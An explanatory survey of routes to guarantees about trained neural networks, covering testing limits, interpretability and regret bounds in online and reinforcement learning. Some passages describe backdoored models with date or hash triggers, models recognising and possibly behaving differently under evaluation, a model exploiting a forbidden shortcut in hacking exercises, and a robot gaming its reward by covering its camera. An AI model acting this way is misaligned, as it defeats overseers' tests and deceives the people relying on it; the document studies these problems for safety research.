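# Regret bounds, heuristic arguments and interpretability as routes to guarantees about a trained neural network

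## What it means to guarantee the behaviour of one trained network

Neural networks are the programs behind chatbots, image recognition and most other current artificial intelligence. Developers judge whether a trained network behaves well mainly by running it on test cases. A smaller line of research tries to predict a network's behaviour from the network itself, by proof where possible and by calculation otherwise. This work falls between learning theory, which studies what training methods can achieve, and interpretability, which studies what happens inside trained networks.

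A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. The input numbers represent text or images, and the output numbers represent a word, a label or an action. The network computes its output in layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. The values passing through are multiplied by the network's weights, a long list of numbers that are fixed across inputs. The intermediate values, called activations, change with each input.

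Training sets a network's weights automatically. It starts with random weights, runs the network on examples, and scores each output with a loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. A procedure called gradient descent calculates which way to shift each weight to reduce the loss slightly, shifts them all, and repeats this many times. The resulting trained network is one fixed set of weights.

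Gross's *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a small trained network that reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should name the largest. It has one layer and roughly 8,000 weights. It outputs a score for each of the 64 possible answers, and its answer is the number with the highest score. On the input 40, 62, 3, 0, it gives 62 a score of 32.6, 61 a score of 16.8 and 63 a score of 0.6, so it correctly answers 62. How often the network is right depends on the input distribution, meaning the probabilities with which different inputs occur. Here the natural choice is to make all combinations of four numbers equally likely. For a chatbot, the input distribution depends on what people type, and nobody can write it down.

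### Training methods and particular weights

Most theorems in machine learning are about training methods. A typical one guarantees that if a certain kind of network is trained on a given number of randomly drawn examples, then with probability at least 95% it will err on at most 8% of new inputs. The 95% is a probability over the training sets that might have been drawn, so the theorem does not rule out that the network in use came from a training set for which the bound fails. Some bounds of this kind also use a few summary figures from the trained weights, such as their overall size, but they ignore what the weights compute.

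In *Low probability estimation* (2025), Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives an example of what such theorems miss. The example is an imagined model that estimates the current year from clues in every document it receives. If its estimate is earlier than 2032, it does what its developers want; otherwise, it does something completely different. A second network without this branch could come from the same training method and data, with the same loss on every example. A theorem that uses only the method, the data and the loss must give both networks the same guarantee. They differ only in their weights, so a guarantee that distinguishes them has to use the weights.

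### Forms of guarantee

M denotes the trained network, x an input and D the input distribution. E denotes an average and P a probability over inputs drawn from D.

| Guarantee | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on every input | M(x) is correct for all x | The four-number network names the largest number on all 16,777,216 possible inputs |
| Average performance above b | E[f(x, M(x))] > b, where f scores the output | It is right on more than 99% of equally likely inputs |
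| Probability of a bad output below p | P[M(x) is bad] < p | A coding assistant deletes files without permission in fewer than one in a billion requests |
| Total loss over time close to the best available | (agent's total loss over T rounds) − (total loss of the best strategy in a comparison set) ≤ R(T) | Over 1,000 days a forecaster makes at most 40 more errors than the best of ten rivals |

The first example in the table is false for Gross's network, and the second is true. Four numbers with 64 values each make 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs, few enough to run them all, and the network gets 99.73% of them right and fails on about 45,000. Running every case is a valid proof when there is enough compute to do it. But ten numbers instead of four would make about 10¹⁸ cases, and a prompt of 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible versions.

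The bad-output guarantee is formally a special case of the guarantee about an average, where f is 1 for an acceptable output and 0 for a bad one, and b is 1 − p. In practice the two need different methods, because a method that is accurate only to within a percentage point is useless when p is one in a billion. Hilton's statement of the problem takes as given an input distribution, a model, and a specification of the catastrophe. The specification is often hard to define formally, since phrases like "without permission" are not mathematical terms, and Hilton grants that this difficulty would remain even if the formal problem were solved.

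The fourth guarantee bounds regret, the agent's excess loss over the best strategy in the comparison set. It covers a run of decisions, during which the agent may learn from its losses. Because regret is relative, a forecaster compared with ten poor forecasters may have low regret and still forecast poorly.

Averages and failure probabilities hold only for the input distribution used to define them, however rigorous the argument. A proof that the four-number network is right on 99% of equally likely inputs gives no useful guarantee to someone who enters only the 45,000 hard ones.

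### What testing buys

Suppose a network fails on a fraction p of inputs, and a tester draws N inputs independently from the distribution the network will face in use. The chance that the network passes all N tests is (1 − p)ᴺ, which for small p is close to e^(−pN) and falls to 5% when pN is about 3. So if the network passes all N tests, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most about 3/N. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons for any N above 30. After 100 operations without a certain complication, a surgeon can rule out only complication rates above about 3%, with the same 95% confidence.

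The rule gives only a weak guarantee for software that very many people use. A million clean tests lower the limit on the failure rate to three in a million, which still allows about 3,000 failures in a billion uses, though the true number may be zero. Lowering the limit to one in a billion takes three billion clean tests.

That is the easier case, in which the test inputs resemble those the network meets in use. Hilton cares about events too rare for a billion test runs to catch mostly because they may not stay rare. The model with the 2032 branch almost never fails on today's documents but may always fail on those from 2032. Testers could put 2032 dates on existing newspaper articles, but a capable model may detect that the dates don't fit the rest of the contents. A trigger based on a cryptographic hash function would be even harder to test for. Such a function scrambles its input in a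 way that is quick to compute but very hard to reverse, so there may be no quick way to find an input whose hash is, say, a long string of zeros. If a network misbehaves only on inputs like that, no feasible amount of testing will find one. An attacker who picked the input first and built its hash into the network as the trigger could cause the misbehaviour at will.

In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director attributes the problem to a lack of understanding. Anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, solves randomly generated mathematics problems, but nobody can predict that rate by analysing how the model works. The director argues that, as a result, nobody knows which changes in the inputs would make the model stop working.

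The 3/N rule also assumes that the network does the same thing under test as in use. System cards, the safety documents that developers publish with their models, increasingly contain evidence against this assumption. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent. GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the runs, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found such awareness in 41.1% of its own test runs, and in 50.6% when the model reasoned at maximum effort. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had seen were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. On hard hacking exercises with a forbidden shortcut planted nearby, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of runs and Astra in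 none, but OpenAI cautioned that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real settings.

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* in November 2026. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes the card's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The blogger expects that later models in the series will always be aware of evaluations unless OpenAI changes course.

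A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. In the replayed Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew 34 flags for serious misconduct and GPT-5.6 Sol drew 73. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, the gap stayed about as wide, and Astra had roughly 57% fewer flags. Awareness that Astra puts into words therefore probably does not explain its better record, but awareness that it leaves out of its written reasoning would not show up in this comparison. A network that detects every test, and behaves well whenever it does, will pass all N of them whatever its failure rate in use. If it detects only some, the rest still count as evidence, but the tester does not know which those are.

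### Looking inside

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to use a network's weights and activations to work out what computation it carries out. Gross quotes the researcher Chris Olah, who compares this to reverse engineering a compiled program to recover the algorithm from the machine code.

Gross summarises the four-number network's algorithm as "Attend more to bigger tokens & copy" (a token is one unit of input, here one of the four numbers). The network turns each number into a list of 32 activations. Its single attention head, the component that moves information between positions, then gives each number an attention score, with higher scores for bigger numbers. A function called softmax converts the scores into shares that add up to one and exaggerates the differences, so the biggest number usually gets most of the total. The head mixes information from the four positions in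 proportion to these shares. The last weights turn the mixture into the 64 output scores, and the number that contributes most to the mixture gets the highest score.

A feature is a pattern in the activations that tracks some property of the input. In this network, the property is a number's size. A circuit is a group of weights that together compute something from features. This network has one circuit that compares sizes and another that copies the largest number to the output. Ablation means disabling a part to find out what it does. For example, forcing the four attention scores to be equal would disable the comparison circuit. If the account above is right, the network should then be unable to pick out the largest number, but it should still prefer the four numbers in its input to the sixty others, because the copying circuit is intact.

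Researchers run the same kind of experiment on commercial models, including one on test awareness. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that Anthropic found features in that model for concepts like "fake or suspicious content", and that these features grew stronger during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed them, the model voiced far fewer suspicions of being tested and in some cases misbehaved more, but it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests accounted for part, but not all, of the model's improvement. This is stronger evidence than a count of remarks about being tested in the model's written reasoning, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and observed the effect.

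However, it is still an experiment on chosen inputs, and it does not quantify the model's behaviour on other inputs. Gross makes a related criticism of how the field checks its explanations. The usual checks measure faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches the mechanisms the network uses. A complete record of the network's computation on every input would be perfectly faithful, but it would be useless for most purposes and impossible to produce for any network of interest. An explanation that supports a guarantee has to be much shorter than the list of cases it covers.

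There are three main routes from a network's weights to a guarantee about its behaviour. The first would use interpretability to show that the network runs a learning algorithm with a regret bound, a theorem that caps the algorithm's regret in every environment of a stated class. The second is a compact proof, a formal proof about the network's performance that uses an interpretation of the weights to avoid checking every input. The third, which ARC has taken, is a heuristic argument, which is weaker than a proof. It estimates what the network does by treating quantities as unrelated until someone points out a relation, at which point the estimate changes.

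## Regret bounds and what they prove about learning algorithms

A regret bound caps what an agent loses by having to learn as it goes. Take an agent that must follow one of N options in each of T rounds, say one of ten weather forecasters each day. After each round it sees how badly every option did, as a loss between 0 and 1. Write ℓₜ(i) for the loss of option i in round t, and ℓₜ for the agent's own loss. The agent's regret is then

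R(T) = Σₜ ℓₜ − minᵢ Σₜ ℓₜ(i)

where both sums run over all T rounds. The subtracted sum belongs to the option that turns out best over the whole run. Nobody can identify that option in advance, so some regret is unavoidable. The usual aim is sublinear regret, meaning regret that grows more slowly than T, because the average regret per round then shrinks towards zero.

### A bound with its proof

The Hedge algorithm achieves this by keeping a weight for each option, starting at 1. After each round, the agent multiplies the weight of option i by e^(−ηℓₜ(i)), where η is a small positive number called the learning rate. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) describes a version in which the agent picks each option with probability proportional to its weight. The agent's loss ℓₜ is then its expected loss over that random pick.

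If η = √(8 ln N / T), then R(T) ≤ √((T/2) ln N). The proof below follows Sasha Rakhlin's MIT lecture notes, *Online Learning* (2008), which treat a variant that blends the options' predictions instead of picking one. The proof tracks the total weight W, which starts at N.

Let L* be the best option's total loss. That option alone finishes with weight e^(−ηL*), and the other weights are positive, so the final total is at least that large:

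ln(W_T / W₀) ≥ −ηL* − ln N

The total also has to shrink whenever the agent suffers losses. Option i's share of the total weight, pᵢ, is the probability that the agent picks it, so one round changes the total by the factor

Wₜ / Wₜ₋₁ = Σᵢ pᵢ e^(−ηℓₜ(i))

This is the average of e^(−ηX), where X is the loss of the randomly picked option. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for any X between 0 and 1, puts the logarithm of that average at no more than −ηE[X] + η²/8. (As a function of η, the logarithm starts at 0 with slope −E[X]. Its second derivative is a variance of X under reweighted probabilities, and no quantity between 0 and 1 has a variance above 1/4.) Since E[X] is the agent's expected loss in that round, adding up all T rounds gives, with L for the agent's total loss,

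ln(W_T / W₀) ≤ −ηL + η²T/8

Putting the two inequalities together and dividing by η leaves

L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

A higher learning rate η reduces the term (ln N)/η, which accounts for the regret from starting with no knowledge of the options, but increases the term ηT/8, which accounts for the regret from overreacting to single rounds. The stated η makes the two terms equal, and their sum is √((T/2) ln N). With 10 options and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.043 and each term is about 53.6, so the regret is at most about 107, or 0.011 per round.

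The proof assumes nothing about where the losses come from, so the bound holds for every sequence of losses, not just for one input distribution. It holds even if an adversary who knows the algorithm and its current weights sets the losses each round, as long as the adversary cannot foresee the random pick. The bound also grows slowly with the number of options, rising from 107 with ten options to 263 with a million.

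No algorithm can guarantee much lower regret. If every loss is a fair coin flip between 0 and 1, any agent's expected loss over 10,000 rounds is 5,000, while the luckiest of ten options loses about 77 less on average. No algorithm can therefore guarantee an expected regret below about 77. Stronger guarantees are possible under easier conditions. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) considers losses drawn independently from fixed distributions, where one option's average loss is lower than every other's by at least Δ. A version of Hedge then has expected regret of at most (4 ln N + 25)/Δ against that option. For ten options and Δ = 0.5, this is about 68, however long the run.

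### Agents that act in the world

A Hedge agent sees what every option would have lost, and the proof takes those losses as given, whatever the agent did earlier. A kitchen robot sees only the results of its own actions, and those actions can have lasting effects, such as a broken plate. Reinforcement learning is the study of agents in this position. Its standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

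*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Vanessa Kosoy, 2019) defines an agent's regret in an environment as the expected utility of the best policy for that environment minus the agent's expected utility. Utility is a sum of rewards, with a reward n rounds ahead weighted by γⁿ. When γ is just below 1, the agent in effect plans about 1/(1 − γ) rounds ahead. The best policy is tailored to the environment from the first round, while the agent is given only the information that the environment belongs to a hypothesis class, the set of environments the theorem covers.

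Bayesian regret is a weaker measure. It starts from a prior, which gives each hypothesis h a probability P(h), and averages:

Bayesian regret = Σₕ P(h) × (regret in environment h)

Posterior sampling is a simple algorithm that keeps this average low. It divides time into episodes of fixed length. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one hypothesis at random, according to the probabilities it currently assigns to them. It follows the best policy for that hypothesis until the episode ends, then updates the probabilities on what it saw. If the hypothesis was true, the agent has acted optimally. If the policy did worse than the hypothesis predicted, the results are evidence against the hypothesis, and the agent will draw it less often.

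*(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (Osband, Russo and Van Roy, 2013) proved a Bayesian regret bound for this algorithm of order τS√(AT), up to logarithmic factors, where τ is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions and T the total number of steps. With 10 states, 4 actions and 20-step episodes, the formula without the logarithmic factors gives 400√T. This is less than T only after 160,000 steps, so in a shorter run the agent could earn no reward and still satisfy the bound. Theorists are still refining the analysis. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concerns how the algorithm compares with the best worst-case regret that any algorithm can achieve.

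Bayesian regret is an average over hypotheses, so it can be low even when the regret under one hypothesis is high. With N equally likely hypotheses, the regret under one of them may be N times the Bayesian regret. This matters because the agent will face only one environment.

### Traps

Posterior sampling learns from its mistakes, so it needs to be able to recover from them. Kosoy gives an example with two actions where it might not. The agent earns 1 per round as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it enters a trap, a state where it earns 0 forever, whatever it does. In a mirror-image environment, a leads to the trap and b is harmless.

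Suppose an algorithm that does not know which environment it is in takes action a in the first round with probability q. It loses nearly everything with probability 1 − q in the original environment and with probability q in the mirror image. At least one of these probabilities is at least 1/2, so in that environment its expected regret over T rounds is at least about T/2. No algorithm can avoid this, because nothing it can safely observe distinguishes the two environments.

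Researchers have mostly avoided the problem by assuming that there are no traps, or by dividing time into episodes. Either the environment resets after each episode, or the definition of regret takes the state at the start of each episode as given. Kosoy points out that an agent can fall into a trap and still have sublinear regret by that definition. The Hedge bound doesn't rule out this kind of failure either. If an agent's first choice did so much damage that all ten options lost 1 in every later round, the agent would have almost no regret, because no option would do better in those rounds. Kosoy adds that algorithms with sublinear regret across general enough classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore by trying things.

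Traps also make planning computationally hard. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy notes that when traps are possible, even approximating the policy with the best average result under the prior is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. This is true even with only a few deterministic hypotheses.

### Asking an adviser

Delegative reinforcement learning regains a regret bound by letting the agent hand a round to an adviser, such as a human operator. The adviser acts, and the agent sees the action and its result. Kosoy assumes that the adviser never takes an action that leads into a trap and, in every state, takes a long-term optimal action with probability above some ε. An adviser can meet these conditions and still be poor at the task. For example, if there are ten actions and none leads into a trap, an adviser who picks at random meets the conditions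 for any ε below 0.1.

The agent starts with N equally likely hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the adviser's habits. It then runs posterior sampling with a safety check:

1. It draws a hypothesis and follows the best policy for it over a fixed number of rounds.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take that action in the current state under every hypothesis still in play. If so, the action cannot lead into a trap, and the agent takes it. Otherwise it delegates.
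3. It updates the probabilities on everything it observes, and drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

In the two-action example, the agent delegates in the first round and sees the adviser take action a. A sane adviser in the mirror-image environment would never do that, so the agent rules out that environment and can take a from then on without delegating again. In general, the agent delegates when its hypotheses give different predictions about what the adviser might do. Watching the adviser tends to show which predictions are right, which limits how often the agent needs to delegate.

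With utility on a scale from 0 to 1, Kosoy's theorem caps regret at a constant times (1 − γ)^(1/4), while the number of delegations grows roughly as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If the planning horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the cap on regret falls to a tenth and the total number of times the agent asks for help rises about tenfold. The adviser keeps the agent safe but may be mediocre at the task, so the agent can end up much better at it than the adviser.

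However, the constant is large. Its fourth power contains the factors N⁶ ln N and 1/ε + A, where A is the number of actions. With ten hypotheses, ten actions and ε = 0.1, these factors multiply to about 46 million. Even if the theorem's other constants are only 1, the cap on regret in each environment exceeds 1, and so guarantees nothing, unless the agent plans more than 46 million rounds ahead. The theorem also covers only finitely many hypotheses, states and actions, and requires setting the algorithm's parameters in advance for the planning horizon.

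The assumption about the adviser is strong because it covers every state, including states that the agent created and the adviser would never have reached alone. A pharmacist may give sound advice about known drugs but not know what is safe to do with a compound the agent has just invented.

### When every hypothesis is false

The bounds for posterior sampling and delegation also assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is one of the hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, call this unrealistic for an agent in the physical world. The world is far more complex than the agent, so the agent cannot work with any set of hypotheses that includes an exact description of the world. Hedge does not need a true model, because its regret is measured only against its N options. Much less theory exists for reinforcement learning when none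 of the hypotheses is true.

Vinayak Pathak, who has written papers on learning theory, doubts that a complex environment always prevents learning. He imagines a learner that must find out which of two functions labels the graphs it submits. One function gives the size of the largest group of points that all connect to one another, and the other gives the size of the largest group with no connections between them. Both are NP-hard to compute, but the learner can tell them apart with a single query. If it submits a graph with every possible connection between n points, the label is n under the first function and 1 under the second. The example shows that a learner can identify a rule that it could never simulate. This isn't enough for low regret, however, because an agent that has to predict the labels of difficult graphs would still perform badly after learning which function produced them.

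Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Kosoy and Appel began to publish in 2020, replaces exact hypotheses with partial ones. An ordinary hypothesis assigns one probability distribution over outcomes to each action, whereas an infra-Bayesian hypothesis M assigns a set of distributions M(a) to each action a, and an adversary may pick any member of the set in each round. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities can describe fairly accurately the robot's movements and the objects it handles, but describing the people around it requires a set of distributions, because their behaviour may depend on what the robot did before.

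The agent values each action by its worst case. The best such value is

V(M) = maxₐ min_{μ ∈ M(a)} E_μ[reward]

and infra-Bayesian regret after T rounds is T × V(M) minus the agent's expected total reward, in the worst environment that fits M. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give a small case. Arm 1 of a slot machine pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Both may change every round in unknown ways. Arm 2 guarantees an average of at least 0.4, so V(M) = 0.4 and the agent always pulls arm 2.

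This standard is less demanding than ordinary regret. If arm 1 always pays with probability 0.7 and arm 2 with 0.4, the agent gives up 300 expected payouts over 1,000 rounds, but its infra-Bayesian regret is zero. A richer hypothesis class can raise the standard. If the class also contains a more precise hypothesis that is true, such as one in which arm 1 always pays with probability at least 0.6, a regret bound for the whole class compares the agent's expected payouts with 0.6 per round. Appel and Kosoy don't compare the agent with the best action in hindsight because, in some environments of this kind, regret by that measure must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

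The algorithm combines an estimator modelled on a prediction market with a rule for choosing actions. Each round, the rule chooses a mix of actions intended either to earn nearly as much as the plausible hypotheses predict, or to produce observations that help rule some of them out. When there are finitely many states and actions, the regret bound over T episodes grows as √T, whereas the best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). A millionfold increase in T thus multiplies the bound by 1,000 instead of 10,000. The algorithm is not computationally efficient, and it is not known whether an efficient one can match its √T rate.

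Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent and compared it with Bayesian agents on a two-armed bandit with traps. One arm gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent is not told which is which. In risky worlds, the arm with the higher reward probability occasionally gives a penalty of 1,000. The Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent prepares for the worse of the two cases.

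| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.000 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 0.015 | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did no better than a Bayesian agent with an accurate prior, and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. Its caution increased its regret in the mostly safe worlds. Each pull of the worse arm there adds 0.4 to regret, so a median regret of 39.6 means that the agent typically pulled it about 99 times. The experiment is also an easier test than the theory calls for, because the misled Bayesian agent's hypotheses included the risky worlds and only its prior was wrong. The infra-Bayesian agent handles only small problems in which actions do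 not change the state, and Aryal and colleagues report that its regret bounds are still linear in time.

### Why Kosoy wants regret bounds for alignment

These results belong to Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, a research programme that dates from 2018 and aims to develop a mathematical theory of intelligent agents. Its purpose is AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. Regret bounds are appealing partly because they count every round, starting with the first. A theorem about the end product of training leaves out what an agent does while it is still learning, and an agent that keeps learning while in use is always in that phase.

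*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also argues that a proof reduces the question of whether a design is safe to the question of whether the proof's assumptions hold. Kosoy compares this with cryptography, where a provably secure protocol doesn't protect someone who uses a birthday as a password. The delegation theorem's assumptions include a finite set of hypotheses that contains the true one and an adviser who never enters a trap, and a critic can attack each assumption separately. Inferring safety from a clean test record also requires assumptions, such as that the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, but the record doesn't list them. Kosoy considers experiments valuable but insufficient alone, because without a theory it is hard to know whether their results extend to larger systems or new settings.

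Kosoy wants bounds that hold in each environment of a class, not only on average over a prior, because there is only one real universe and an agent that does well on average might do badly in it. Such bounds also show how much data an agent needs to learn something. If an alignment plan relies on an AI system learning human values, the plan's designers need to know whether the system can learn them in a practical amount of time.

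Learning can be slow even when the environment is simple and has no traps. In one of Kosoy's examples, a terminal pays a reward only after the agent enters a secret string of bits. If the password is 20 bits long, the agent needs over 500,000 attempts on average, even though a short program describes the whole environment. A general bound therefore cannot guarantee fast learning in every environment that has a short description.

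In a comment on another framework for safety guarantees, Pathak questions more broadly how useful a guarantee proved within a model of the world is if nobody knows what happens when the real world differs from the model. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses partly answer this doubt because they leave unspecified whatever the agent cannot model, but the true environment must still lie within the sets they allow.

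Kosoy wrote in 2023 that the agenda had met no obstacle that cast doubt on the whole project, but that most of the work was still ahead. According to a later review of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, progress is limited by a shortage of researchers to take up the problems that are ready to work on.

### Catastrophes and the choice of loss

The Hedge bound of 107 allows an agent to suffer the maximum loss in 107 more rounds than the best option does. This is acceptable if a loss of 1 stands for a wrong weather forecast, but not if it stands for a fatal accident. Developers could reserve a loss of 1 for catastrophes and rate an ordinary error at 0.0001, but a regret of 107 could then consist of either about a million ordinary errors or 107 catastrophes. To rule out even one catastrophe, the bound would have to be below 1, and with ten options √((T/2) ln N) is already 1.07 after a single round.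 The algorithm also reacts slowly, since at the learning rate of 0.043 one catastrophe reduces an option's weight by only about 4%.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these chances over the whole run. Small risks add up quickly. A 0.01% risk per round leaves only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 rounds. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) explains that sublinear regret is too weak a goal here, because the total regret over the run must approach zero as the planned run gets longer. An agent that will operate for longer therefore has to take less risk from the start.

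Plaut and colleagues show that, in general, an agent either asks a human mentor for help constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of acting belongs to a class that an agent could learn in the ordinary online setting, where mistakes are harmless, both the regret and the rate of asking for help can approach zero. As in Kosoy's delegation theorem, safety depends on a person who already knows what is dangerous.

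All of these bounds are relative to a given loss or reward, which may not express what people want. If a cleaning robot's reward depends on how clean the room looks through its camera, the optimal policy may be to cover the lens with a picture of a clean room. A strong regret bound would then guarantee that the robot comes close to this policy. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* treats a version of this as an open problem, because standard theory defines rewards over what an agent observes, while people care about things they never observe directly, such as how many people suffer from malaria. Defining harm for a real system is even harder.

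Every theorem here also concerns an algorithm whose steps someone wrote down, so anyone can read a program for Hedge and confirm that it multiplies each weight by e^(−ηℓₜ(i)). Nobody wrote down the steps that a trained network follows, because gradient descent found its weights. Online gradient descent has a regret bound, which MIT also proves, but the proof requires the loss to be a linear function of the numbers the algorithm adjusts, and a neural network's loss is not linear in its weights. Kosoy thinks it plausible that existing deep learning methods already learn in roughly the way the agenda hopes to describe, but a theorem proving this would still be about the training method. For a regret bound to cover a trained network, someone would have to show that its particular weights carry out an algorithm that has one.

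## Carrying a regret bound over to a trained network

A regret guarantee for a trained network can start from the training method, from a sample of the network's behaviour, or from an inspection of the weights showing that the network does nearly the same thing as an algorithm with a known regret bound.

### Networks that keep training

Online gradient descent adjusts the weights a little after every round. Its regret bound covers convex losses as well as linear ones. A convex function never dips below any of its tangents, so the slope at the current weights limits how much better any other weights could have been. A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, but *Provable Regret Bounds for Deep Online Learning and Control* (Chen, Minasyan et al., 2021) proves a regret bound for very wide networks.

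In each round, the network receives an input, produces an output and incurs a loss, and gradient descent then updates the weights. The algorithm keeps the weights within a small distance of their random starting values. Inside this region, the output of a very wide network is almost a linear function of its weights, so the loss falls below its tangents by at most a small amount ε. The usual proof still works with an extra ε per round, so the regret over T rounds is at most the usual bound plus εT.

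In terms of the number of rounds T and the width m (the number of activations in each layer), the result has the form

R(T) ≤ a√T + bT/m^(1/6)

where a and b depend on the network's depth, the steepness of the loss and similar quantities. The second term grows as fast as T does, and only a wider network reduces it. Leaving out constant factors, an average regret of 0.01 per round takes 10,000 rounds and a width of 10¹².

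The theorem assumes that every input vector has length 1 and that the loss is convex in the network's output and has a bounded slope. The comparison set contains only networks in the same small region. To ensure that these networks can do something useful, Chen and colleagues require that they can fit any labels to any k inputs that are not too close together. The required width then contains the factor k³⁶, which for k = 10 is 10³⁶ activations per layer before counting the other factors.

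Chen and colleagues extend the result to controllers that act over episodes of K steps. Each state depends linearly on the previous state and action, plus a disturbance that an adversary may choose. The required network width now contains K⁴⁶. Every episode has its own starting state, so the theorem does not cover traps that outlast an episode.

These bounds cover a network whose weights change every round. Freezing the weights removes the guarantee, unless the inputs come independently from one fixed distribution. In that case, a copy saved at a random round has an expected loss on new inputs within R(T)/T of the loss of the best network in the region. But this expectation also averages over the training data and the choice of round, so the result is again a theorem about a training method.

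Feder, Urbanke and Fogel (2025), in *The Universality Lens*, avoid the extreme widths by studying an idealised learner. It averages the predictions of all possible settings of a network's weights, and gives more influence to settings that have predicted the data well so far. Over n predictions, its expected excess loss in bits is at most

nε² + log₂(1/w)

where w is the share of all settings whose predictions are, on average, within ε² of the truth. If w is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the second term is 1,000 bits, which is only 0.001 bits per prediction over a million predictions. Even in an enormous network w need not be tiny, because many settings of the weights compute nearly the same function. The theorem assumes that one of the settings describes the source of the data exactly. Feder and colleagues note that a noisy form of gradient descent samples settings with the right probabilities, so a group of trained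 networks can approximate the learner. One trained network is a single draw from that group, and the bound does not cover it.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a mathematical theory of training is emerging, which it calls learning mechanics. Its evidence includes simplified networks whose training researchers can solve exactly, infinite-width limits, and simple laws for how performance improves with scale. It also concedes that developers still find training methods largely by trial and error. Most of this work predicts coarse averages and favours accurate predictions of typical behaviour over rigorous worst-case bounds. A regret bound is a worst-case statement, so even a mature learning mechanics might not supply one.

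A theory of training could still help interpretability by explaining which internal structures training produces. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. The bound for very wide networks helps little here, because the weights of those networks hardly move and their features stay nearly as random as they were at the start, while networks in practice learn structured representations.

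### Frozen networks that learn from their input

A network can learn without changing its weights if its input contains a record of what has happened so far. A transformer, the type of network behind current chatbots, can read a list of past actions and rewards and output probabilities for the next action. Its choices can improve as the list grows, which researchers call in-context learning. The fixed weights then act as a learning algorithm, so it makes sense to ask how much regret those particular weights have.

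In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer on many decision problems to predict the best action from a record of earlier interactions. The ideal prediction gives each action its probability of being the best one, given the record. A network that picks actions with these probabilities is doing posterior sampling, which has a regret bound. Lee and colleagues proved regret guarantees for the resulting in-context algorithm and showed that it can learn faster than the algorithms that generated its training data.

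How much training this takes is the subject of a theorem by Lin, Bai and Mei (2023), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*. Suppose a transformer trains on n records, each T rounds long, and learns to predict what some expert algorithm would do at each point. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ its expected total reward differs from the expert's by at most

cT²√r × (√(log(NT/δ)/n) + √ε)

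where c is a constant. N is roughly the number of distinguishable networks that training chooses from, and ε reflects how closely the best of them can match the expert. The factor r compares the expert with the algorithm that generated the records. It equals 1 if they are the same, but it can grow exponentially with T if they are different.

Lin and colleagues apply this to LinUCB, an algorithm for problems where an action's reward is a linear function of its known properties. LinUCB prefers actions whose rewards look high or uncertain, and its regret grows roughly as √T. Here log N may grow as T^3.5, so keeping the imitation error below √T takes about T^6.5 records, or about 10¹⁵ for 200 rounds, even without the remaining factors.

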